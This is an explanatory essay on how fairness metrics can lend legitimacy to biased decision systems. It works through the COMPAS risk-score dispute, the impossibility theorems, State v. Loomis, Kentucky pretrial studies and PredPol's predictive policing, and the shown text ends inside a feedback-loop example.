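# How fairness metrics can lend legitimacy to unfair decision systems

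## What fairness metrics measure and what critics say they conceal

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a decision system treats different groups, such as races or sexes. The system might be a risk score that judges consult before releasing a defendant, software that ranks job applicants, or a model that picks welfare claims for investigation. Practitioners call testing a system against one or more of these metrics a bias audit, and organisations cite the results as evidence that their systems do not discriminate. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques of the field, recounts how disputes over employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s led researchers to write formal definitions of fairness between groups. Those researchers also found that some of the definitions were incompatible.

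Critics say that a good result on a fairness metric can itself do harm by making a discriminatory, useless or unjust system look scientifically approved. Part of this criticism is arithmetical and can be shown with a small example.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system predicts which people police will rearrest within two years, and flags those it rates as high risk. It assesses two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people are rearrested. The system flags 50 people, 35 of whom are rearrested, which leaves 15 mistaken flags, 15 misses and 35 people rightly left unflagged. In group B, 30 people are rearrested. The system flags 30 people, 21 of whom are rearrested, which leaves 9 mistaken flags, 9 misses and 61 people rightly left unflagged. The base rate, or the share of a group that is rearrested, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

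| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Share of flags that are correct | flagged people with the outcome ÷ flagged people | 35/50 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% |
| False negative rate | misses ÷ people with the outcome | 15/50 = 30% | 9/30 = 30% |
| False positive rate | mistaken flags ÷ people without the outcome | 15/50 = 30% | 9/70 ≈ 13% |

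Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write it as P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0), meaning that the probability of a flag (ŷ = 1) is the same whichever group (s) a person belongs to. The example fails this test. It passes predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to have the outcome, because that share is 70% in both groups. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list equal error rates as one notion of fairness and include the question "Which error measures, exactly?" In the example, false negative rates are equal across the groups, but false positive rates differ.

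So a vendor could truthfully report that flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and that the system misses the same share of future rearrests in each. A civil rights lawyer could also truthfully report that the same system flags group A far more often, and that people in group A who will not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. These disparities can arise without anyone manipulating the numbers. Even a perfect predictor would fail demographic parity here, since it would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B. When base rates differ, a system whose flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong cannot equalise the share of correct flags and both error rates at once. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use.

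Calibration is a stricter version of predictive parity for systems that output a score. It requires each score to correspond to the same observed risk in every group. In an example from University of Toronto slides, a risk score of 40% should mean a 40% chance of the outcome, whichever group the person belongs to. If we treat the flag above as a score with two levels, "high" means a 70% chance of rearrest in both groups, but "low" means a 30% chance in group A (15 of the 50 people without a flag) and only 13% in group B (9 of 70). The example therefore has predictive parity but lacks calibration, so a company that reports only predictive parity has not shown that its scores are calibrated.

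US employment guidelines compare selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing who would have done the job well. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a flag in the example meant an interview, group B's ratio would be 30/50, or 0.6. If a flag meant rejection, 50% of group A and 70% of group B would be selected, and group A's ratio would be about 0.71, which is also below 0.8.

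A low ratio does not settle a legal case, though. In US law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Even if a plaintiff shows the disadvantage, the employer can win by proving that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and that employers would still be liable for disparate impact under the statute.

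### Tech-washing and its relatives

Terms for misusing this kind of evidence are modelled on "greenwashing". Tech-washing, a term used in debates about policing, is the use of technology's appearance of objectivity to shield biased practices from challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes it as defending outcomes as unbiased because they came from "math". Tech-washing does not require a fairness metric. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict school-leavers' grades during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm systematically downgraded students from lower-income schools, while its defenders called it fair and objective, until protests forced a change of position. *Equity Bias* (2026) gives this as an example of ethics washing, which it defines as adopting fairness metrics as "performance rather than reform", so the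 two terms overlap in use.

Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values. They had in mind a company that shows an auditor a misleading explanation of a model whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. *Fair Enough?*, by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, extends the term to fairness techniques more generally, including the selective use of simple ones. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* applies the term "audit washing" to inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, that give false assurance of compliance with laws and norms.

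Tech-washing, ethics washing, fairwashing and audit washing differ in the source of the unearned credibility. In tech-washing it comes from the technology itself, in ethics washing from a display of ethical concern, in fairwashing from a false picture of a particular model, and in audit washing from an inspection. All four could appear in one press release about a hiring tool.

### The charge, taken apart

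Stated loosely, the charge is that fairness metrics legitimise unfair systems. That bundles together several claims which need different evidence and could fail separately.

The easiest criticism to establish is that a metric captures only part of fairness. If the system in the example flagged people by coin toss, it would on average flag 50% of each group, with false positive and false negative rates of 50% in both and an impact ratio of 1.0. It would have demographic parity and equal error rates but predict nothing. It would fail predictive parity, with 50% of flags correct in group A and 30% in group B, but only because the base rates differ. An impact ratio does not measure validity, which is whether a tool predicts what it is said to predict. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the question for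 any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

According to the Toronto slides, demographic parity also permits an employer to accept qualified people from one group and random people from the other. Suppose each group has 100 candidates, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would be good at the job. The employer hires all 50 good candidates from group A and 50 people at random from group B. The selection rates are equal, but on average only 15 of the hires from group B will be good at the job. The other 15 good candidates in group B are rejected by chance, and colleagues may conclude that the group is less able.

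Equal selection rates for large groups can hide unequal rates for the subgroups within them. For example, a system might assess equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If it selects 70% of Black men and white women but 30% of Black women and white men, it selects 50% of men, of women, of Black people and of white people. Regoli and colleagues note that checking every combination is impractical because the number of subgroups grows exponentially while the number of people in each shrinks, until the statistics are unreliable.

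Comparing rates does not address every question of fairness. Weinberg reports an argument by the researchers Green and Hu that equating statistical parity with fairness sidesteps whether a tool's basic purpose is just and whether people receive the fair procedure they are entitled to. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the recommendation system of the nonprofit micro-lender Kiva, found that stakeholders also raised fairness concerns that comparing how benefits are distributed did not cover.

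Critics also say that the metric is picked by someone with an interest in the answer. In the table above, a vendor can publish the 70% and 70% and leave out the 30% and 13% without saying anything false. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this to p-hacking, where a scientist tries analysis after analysis until one produces a statistically significant result. The paper distinguishes shopping among metrics from a subtler trick, which keeps one metric and adds or drops the attributes (race, sex, age and so on) that the test covers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for auditing language models, warns that companies may audit only the metrics on which they do well. Meding and Hagendorff also point out that an investigator who wants to find discrimination can search for an unfavourable metric in the same way.

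The charge that metrics legitimize unfair systems also depends on how an audience responds to them, which neither of these claims addresses. Critics hold that people read a good score as approval of the whole system. According to Weinberg, Green and Hu attribute to the field the belief that a system's procedures and outcomes are "necessarily fair" once it satisfies the chosen criteria. That is a claim about specialists, and it is weak evidence of how judges, employers or the public respond to a passed audit, which is an empirical question. According to the computer scientist Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, vendors of hiring software offer clients peace of mind on the ground that their products have passed bias audits, which suggests that the vendors at least expect clients to respond to a passed audit.

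The last claim is that the approval reduces scrutiny. The German Marshall Fund paper warns of a "permission structure" around poorly designed systems. Weinberg's survey, drawing on the historian Rodrigo Ochigame, describes a suggestive precedent. When US civil rights and feminist activists attacked the use of risk classes in pricing insurance, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical and apolitical matter. The argument shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk at all to whether the predictions were accurate. But this claim is the hardest part of the charge to prove, because it depends on what scrutiny a system would have faced without the good score. Narayanan, who is otherwise severe on the field, writes that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements forestall deeper reform, but concedes that this is hard to test empirically.

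These claims can all be true even if no one acts in bad faith. Regoli and colleagues distinguish automation bias, an unwarranted trust in automated decisions, from cherry-picking approaches to create a false impression, which they consider worse. An official who sees a rate of 70% in both groups and honestly concludes that the system treats them alike has not cherry-picked, and may not know that the other rates exist. Outsiders also have difficulty establishing intent. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally.

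The distinction between deliberate selection and honest use matters mostly for remedies. Safeguards from the sciences can help against deliberate selection. Analysts can be required to register their planned tests with a neutral party, publish the results whatever they are, and correct for the number of attributes tested. Meding and Hagendorff think such safeguards work against manipulation of attributes, but that defences against picking a favourable metric are still at an early stage. Registration does little for an honest official, who needs to know what the figure leaves out. Narayanan's advice is more relevant there. He argues that metrics are at best diagnostics that signal a need for investigation, and never conditions that settle whether a system is fair.

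### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of measurement reply that disparities are harder to contest when nobody measures them. Narayanan partly agrees. Bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and he says civil rights groups have used this to draw new attention to old inequalities. He also lists cases in which companies or governments acted to address bias, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

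Some defenders go further and treat better measurement as the remedy for washing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents a framework that spells out the moral choices behind each group metric, so that an auditor can test a company's claim of fairness against the values the claim assumes. The Kiva researchers found the usual comparisons too narrow and proposed a wider set of metrics to start discussions among the lender's staff.

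Measuring fairness between groups requires data on who belongs to which group, and collecting it is contentious. A developer who never records applicants' religion cannot check directly for religious discrimination, and Regoli and colleagues leave open whether developers should collect such details for that purpose alone. In the United States, companies with at least 100 employees have had to file yearly counts of their staff by sex, race and ethnicity since 1966, but the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending that requirement. In *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, Greene (2026) quotes Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who said that "Discrimination does not go away when you don't assess it" and that it only becomes harder to prove. The agency argues that its own investigative powers are a more reliable tool, and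 that the reports may promote discrimination by encouraging employers to correct statistical imbalances through decisions based on race and sex.

Counts of existing staff are not enough to calculate a selection rate, which also depends on who applied and was turned down. For that calculation, a separate and less noticed EEOC proposal probably matters more. The National Law Review article describes it as a plan to end the requirement to keep records that permit analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Those records are needed to calculate an impact ratio.

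## COMPAS: a risk score judged fair by one measure and unfair by another

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, now does business as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, where the data for the dispute over COMPAS come from, most defendants answer a questionnaire when jail staff book them. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the company labels low risk (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). According to Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the questionnaire covers prior arrests, criminal behaviour among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality, but not race. Critics have described the risk score as a product of 137 inputs. In its *Official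 Response to Science Advances*, equivant calls that an error, saying that the great majority of those items record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The company keeps the weights secret.

Officials use the scores for different kinds of decisions. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article by the news organisation ProPublica that made the tool famous, described risk scores informing decisions at every stage of a case, from setting bond amounts onwards. Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin the scores have appeared in the reports that judges read before sentencing, and New York's parole board has used them in deciding whom to release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which cites work from 2025, describes COMPAS as still in use in many US states and localities for bail, sentencing and parole. There seems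 to be no national register of which agency uses which tool for which decision, so a firm list for 2026 would be hard to compile.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, as Florida State University researchers had done in their study of the county, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010). The reporters checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if police arrested that person for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

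For the central comparison, ProPublica used the 7,214 people with two years of records, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. These are the figures for the two largest groups, with a few rates worked out from ProPublica's counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrest within two years) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
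| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrest among people with a low score | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

Among people whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those whom police rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. So both kinds of error favoured white defendants, at least where a high score leads to detention.

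The gap appears in several analyses of the data. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. This addressed some critics' objection that including medium scores set the bar too low. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that the odds of a mistaken flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The gap also appeared among people facing only misdemeanour charges and people with few previous offences.

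This was not the first claim that such tools harm Black defendants. Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, attributes the investigation's impact to its putting a number on that harm, using data the public had not seen before. Outsiders used a fairness metric to undermine the legitimacy of COMPAS, which is a point in favour of measurement.

### Northpointe's defence

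Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. The company's analysts argued for predictive parity, and COMPAS does well on that measure, with 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants rearrested. That gap is at the edge of what chance alone would produce in samples like these. ProPublica had published both percentages itself. In a separate rebuttal, the criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues argued for calibration, and Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race.

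*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a good reason to want a score to correspond to the same risk in each group. If it didn't, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. A judge who knew that a Black defendant's 7 corresponded to the same risk as a white defendant's 5 would be tempted to correct for race.

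But the ten scores are only roughly calibrated by race, and the labels less so. Black defendants labelled "low" risk had a 35% chance of rearrest, compared with 29% for white defendants, presumably because more of the Black defendants in that band had scores of 3 or 4. Calibration by race also does not guarantee calibration by other characteristics, such as sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score were rearrested within two years, but only 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, which Broward County did not use. A county official who cited calibration as proof of fairness would therefore have had to explain why the scores were not calibrated by sex.

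The tool was also not very accurate for anyone. In ProPublica's data, when one of two randomly chosen defendants was rearrested sooner than the other, the COMPAS risk category ranked the pair correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was almost the same for Black and white defendants. Northpointe's own study had reported 68% and cited a rule of thumb that sets the threshold for satisfactory accuracy at 70%. The company also objected to how ProPublica calculated its lower figure. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the method takes time into account, and could therefore properly include people with less than two years of follow-up.

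Most of the public argument, though, was about race and which comparison to make. In a study of how the two sides argued, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019) classifies the choices of error measure and accuracy measure as strategies in the debate. That description seems right, but it does not make either number false.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two results are connected by arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of its flagged people who are rearrested, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate. In a group of N people:

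1. pN people are rearrested, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them. That gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, and mistaken flags are the remaining 1 − PPV. So for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, which makes pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags in total.
3. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken flags divided by the number of people who are not rearrested, which is (1 − p)N.

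N cancels, and the result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds however the system works, whether the flags come from software, a judge's hunches or a coin toss, as long as some of them are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs and the other two do not, so the false positive rates must differ unless the flags are never wrong.

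The Broward counts fit, as they must:

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product, which is the FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The last column shows that the difference in base rates explains much of the disparity, but not all of it. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS, at this cutoff, flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and only 52% of the white defendants who were. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrows the gap a little.

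Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no flags. The first of its three conditions is calibration within groups, which means that each score equals the observed risk in each group. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not have it. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

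For the core of the proof, let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p₁ − p₂)(x − y) = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two base rates. If they differ, x − y must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

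Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result, which shows that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Neither was close to true of COMPAS in Broward County.

### What the theorem licenses

The theorem shows that ProPublica and Northpointe could both report true numbers about the same tool, but it does not show that either number settles whether the tool is just. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation about how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes a sharper comment from Green and Hu, who say that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

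The theorem does not excuse the particular gap in Broward County, where the two groups had false positive rates of 45% and 23%. Some difference was mathematically unavoidable given predictive parity, the base rates and the tool's accuracy, but its size was not fixed. The middle factor in Chouldechova's equation shrinks towards zero as the flags become more accurate, and the false positive rates of both groups shrink with it. A county can also change the cutoff, or use different cutoffs for different groups, though each option has drawbacks.

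The gap's effect on people depends on what officials do with a flag. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who are not rearrested, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If a flag meant twelve months and no flag meant none, the Broward rates would mean that Black defendants who are not rearrested serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. She also modelled a hypothetical version using sentence ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, and found longer average sentences for Black defendants at every level of charge except the most serious, where the samples were small. If a flag led to help with housing or addiction instead, the same false positive rates would mean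 that more Black defendants received help they did not strictly need, which few people would call discrimination against them.

The numbers are true of ProPublica's dataset, but that dataset contains a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the reporters dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, but kept them if they had already been rearrested. This inflated the overall rearrest rate, which is 45.1% in the dataset and 36.2% after the correction. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the second only among people who were. But it lowers the share of flags that were correct. If the error rates for the whole sample stay as ProPublica reported them, Chouldechova's equation puts that share at about 52%, down from 61%. The correction therefore barely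 affects ProPublica's main finding, but it makes the kind of figure that Northpointe relied on look worse in absolute terms, since nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

Both sides of the dispute count rearrest as reoffending in every rate they use, and this problem affects them about equally. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people who were not rearrested probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the base rates are wrong, and so is any fairness metric that uses them. She says this could make assessments like hers misleading.

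Defenders of risk scores can also cite the theorem, because it applies to any way of assigning risk. A judge who relies on experience faces the same conflict, though without producing scores that a journalist could request. Chouldechova ends her paper by citing a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and she argues against abandoning the tools because of bad headlines. Her argument is about accuracy, however, and a tool can be more accurate than a judge but still not accurate enough for the decision.

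### Are unequal error rates unfair?

One way to resolve the conflict between the metrics is to ask which of them fairness requires. Hedden argues that it requires none of the usual ones, except possibly calibration. He uses an invented case in which nobody could plausibly be treated unfairly.

Suppose each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No better method of prediction exists, and the algorithm ignores the rooms. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in the proportions on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

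The algorithm's error rates still differ between the rooms. In room A it predicts heads for 12 people and is right about 9 of them, which gives a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%. In room B it predicts heads for 10 and is right about 6, and both rates are 40%. Predictive parity also fails, because 75% of the predictions of heads are correct in room A and 60% in room B. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that the others cannot be necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm violates them.

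Room A is full of clear cases and room B of borderline ones, and any honest predictor makes more mistakes about borderline cases. Two groups of defendants could differ in a similar way. The argument helps Northpointe only a little, because it rules out predictive parity as well as equal error rates as measures of fairness.

Hedden himself says that his example is not realistic, and it may not carry over fully to race, which shapes people's lives in a way that rooms do not. He maintains that one case is enough to refute a claim of necessity, which seems logically correct. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with three colleagues. They distinguish predictions based on data about the individual, like the label on a person's own coin, from predictions based on data about other, similar people. COMPAS makes the second kind, and on their view a criterion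 that is unnecessary for the first kind may still be necessary for the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objects to calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's example, because a score that is calibrated for one pair of groups will fail for others unless it predicts perfectly. She concludes that a score never simply "means the same thing" for everyone, and the Broward figures for men and women support her argument.

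In 2020, a year before Hedden's article, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman took a position between these camps. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. When officials decide how to balance needless detentions against releases of people who go on to offend, they judge how bad each error is. Hellman argues that fairness requires them to weigh those errors the same way for Black and white defendants. A different ratio in each group suggests that officials may not have done so. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so she treats a difference as evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness in itself.

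In Broward County the difference is large. COMPAS made 805 mistaken flags and 532 misses among Black defendants, or about three mistaken flags for every two misses. Among white defendants it made 349 mistaken flags and 461 misses, or about three for every four. The difference may have innocent explanations, such as the base rates and ProPublica's use of the same cutoff for everybody, or less innocent ones, such as a questionnaire that counts arrests in neighbourhoods where police make more of them. The ratio doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to examine the inputs, the arrest data and the way the county uses the scores.

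Hedden and Hellman disagree less than the labels suggest. He accepts that a violation of the other criteria may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on the population, and she accepts that it is only evidence. They still differ mostly over how suspicious to be at the outset. There is no reason for suspicion in the coin case, but there is plenty in American policing, and that background does more to justify an investigation than the error rates could on their own. Narayanan also asks whether the use of COMPAS would be just if there were no racial disparity.

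### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court made of it

Two months after ProPublica's investigation, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges related to driving a car that police had linked to a shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, the score reflected data about groups and not about him, and it took his sex into account.

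The court upheld the sentence. On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis could at least verify his own answers and the public records used in the score, and it noted that other states had carried out validation studies. On sex, it accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so including sex made the tool more accurate. The Broward results for women support that reasoning, though they don't settle whether sentences should depend partly on sex. The outcome also depended heavily on the other reasons the trial judge had given for the sentence.

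The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the determining factor in a sentence. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals, that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's findings, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and did not try to resolve the dispute.

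*Loomis* is mixed evidence that metrics legitimise unfair systems. No fairness metric persuaded the court that COMPAS was fair, and an unfavourable one led it to add a warning. But the court allowed continued use of a tool whose workings it could not inspect, because it was satisfied by general assurances about accuracy and the presence of a human judge. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurrence that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The warnings are also weak, because a judge who reads that a score may be racially skewed does not learn how large the skew might be or what to do about it, and still sees the score on the same page.

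### Kentucky: the same score in different courtrooms

A risk score affects defendants only through what judges do with it, and the best evidence of how judges use scores comes from a tool other than COMPAS. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. As with COMPAS, the question is whether statistics about scores translate into fair decisions.

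The legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson studied the results. Narayanan quotes her finding that the risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. She found that the gap was not caused by the score being more biased than the judges' own discretion.

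For example, suppose that a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and an urban county has 50 of each. The reform raises the release rate by 20 percentage points for both groups in the rural county and by 5 points for both groups in the urban one. Across the two counties, the release rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and by 7.5 points for Black defendants. The reform would widen the racial gap even if the score were perfectly calibrated and had equal error rates for both groups.

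The economist Alex Albright studied cases in which judges depart from the recommendation that accompanies a score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. Because this disparity arises when judges override the recommendation, defenders of algorithms can fairly cite it as a reason to give judges less discretion.

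Yet some overrides correct for things the score leaves out. Narayanan cites research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges often departed from a risk assessment because the defendant was young and, in their view, less culpable. Youth, however, raises a risk score. In ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to receive a medium or high score, with criminal history and later rearrest held constant. A rule that bound judges to the score would have stopped this leniency along with the overrides that Albright found.

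## Predictive policing and the charge of tech-washing

Unlike COMPAS, which rates people, place-based predictive policing rates small areas, and police departments use the ratings to decide where officers should go between calls. The best-known product was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

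### From crime reports to patrol boxes

A department that bought PredPol set up an automatic feed of its crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The software used only the type, place and time of each past crime. It divided the city into squares of 500 by 500 feet, each about the size of a city block, and estimated a crime rate for every square and shift. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for square n at time t:

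λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's long-run baseline. The sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω, so a burglary yesterday counts for more than a burglary last spring. θ is the expected number of further crimes that one crime sets off. Both terms come from recorded crime, so a square where police record more crime gets a higher rate whether or not more crime happens there.

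The software then marked the highest-ranked squares on a map. In the large US city that Jabri (2021) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, it marked 24 in each police district for each shift, and the company suggested that officers spend about six minutes an hour in them.

PredPol claimed its software was less biased because it used no data on race. The company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other kinds of predictive policing. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, added that victims themselves supplied the crime data, according to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation that covers technology. His point has some merit, because officers have a lot of discretion over whom to search for drugs but much less over which burglaries come to their attention. But many US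 neighbourhoods are segregated, so a formula that uses location but not race can still send patrols mostly to one racial group.

### The allegation and the word

The charge of tech-washing is older than the 2021 report that put "tech-wash" in its title. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, argued that passing decisions through software few people understand "lends unwarranted legitimacy to biased policing strategies". They wrote that a police chief once had to justify where patrols went, but could now point to a machine that seemed scientific and race-neutral.

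The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), a US professional body, set up a task force on predictive policing in 2017. The task force heard from technologists, police, academics and community groups in five cities. Its report, *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, alleges that police records reflect where police have looked for crime, and that software trained on those records sends officers back to the same places. It adds that people tend to believe a computer's output over a person's, and that vendors invoke trade secrecy even against defendants' subpoenas. The report says that by "tech-washing" biased practices, police can justify more surveillance of neighbourhoods they already over-police "under the veneer of technological neutrality and objectivity". It recommends that police not use such systems, according to NACDL's *Disrupting Minority Report* (2021), a notice for a conference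 panel. When The Markup published its findings on PredPol a few months later, the technology blog Techdirt ran the headline *Unsecured Data Leak Shows Predicitive Policing Is Just Tech-Washed*.

The charge has a mechanical part, about patrols and records, and a social part, about who believes the output. NACDL presents the feedback loop as a finding, but whether such a loop occurs depends on details that are easier to see in a small example.

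### A feedback loop in two districts

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month. Residents of each district report 20 of them, and a patrol discovers 10 more in whichever district it visits. A starts with 60 crimes on record and B with 50, only because police used to spend more time in A. Each month the chief sends the one available patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

| End of month | Records in A | Records in B | Next patrol goes to |
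|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | A |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | A |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | A |
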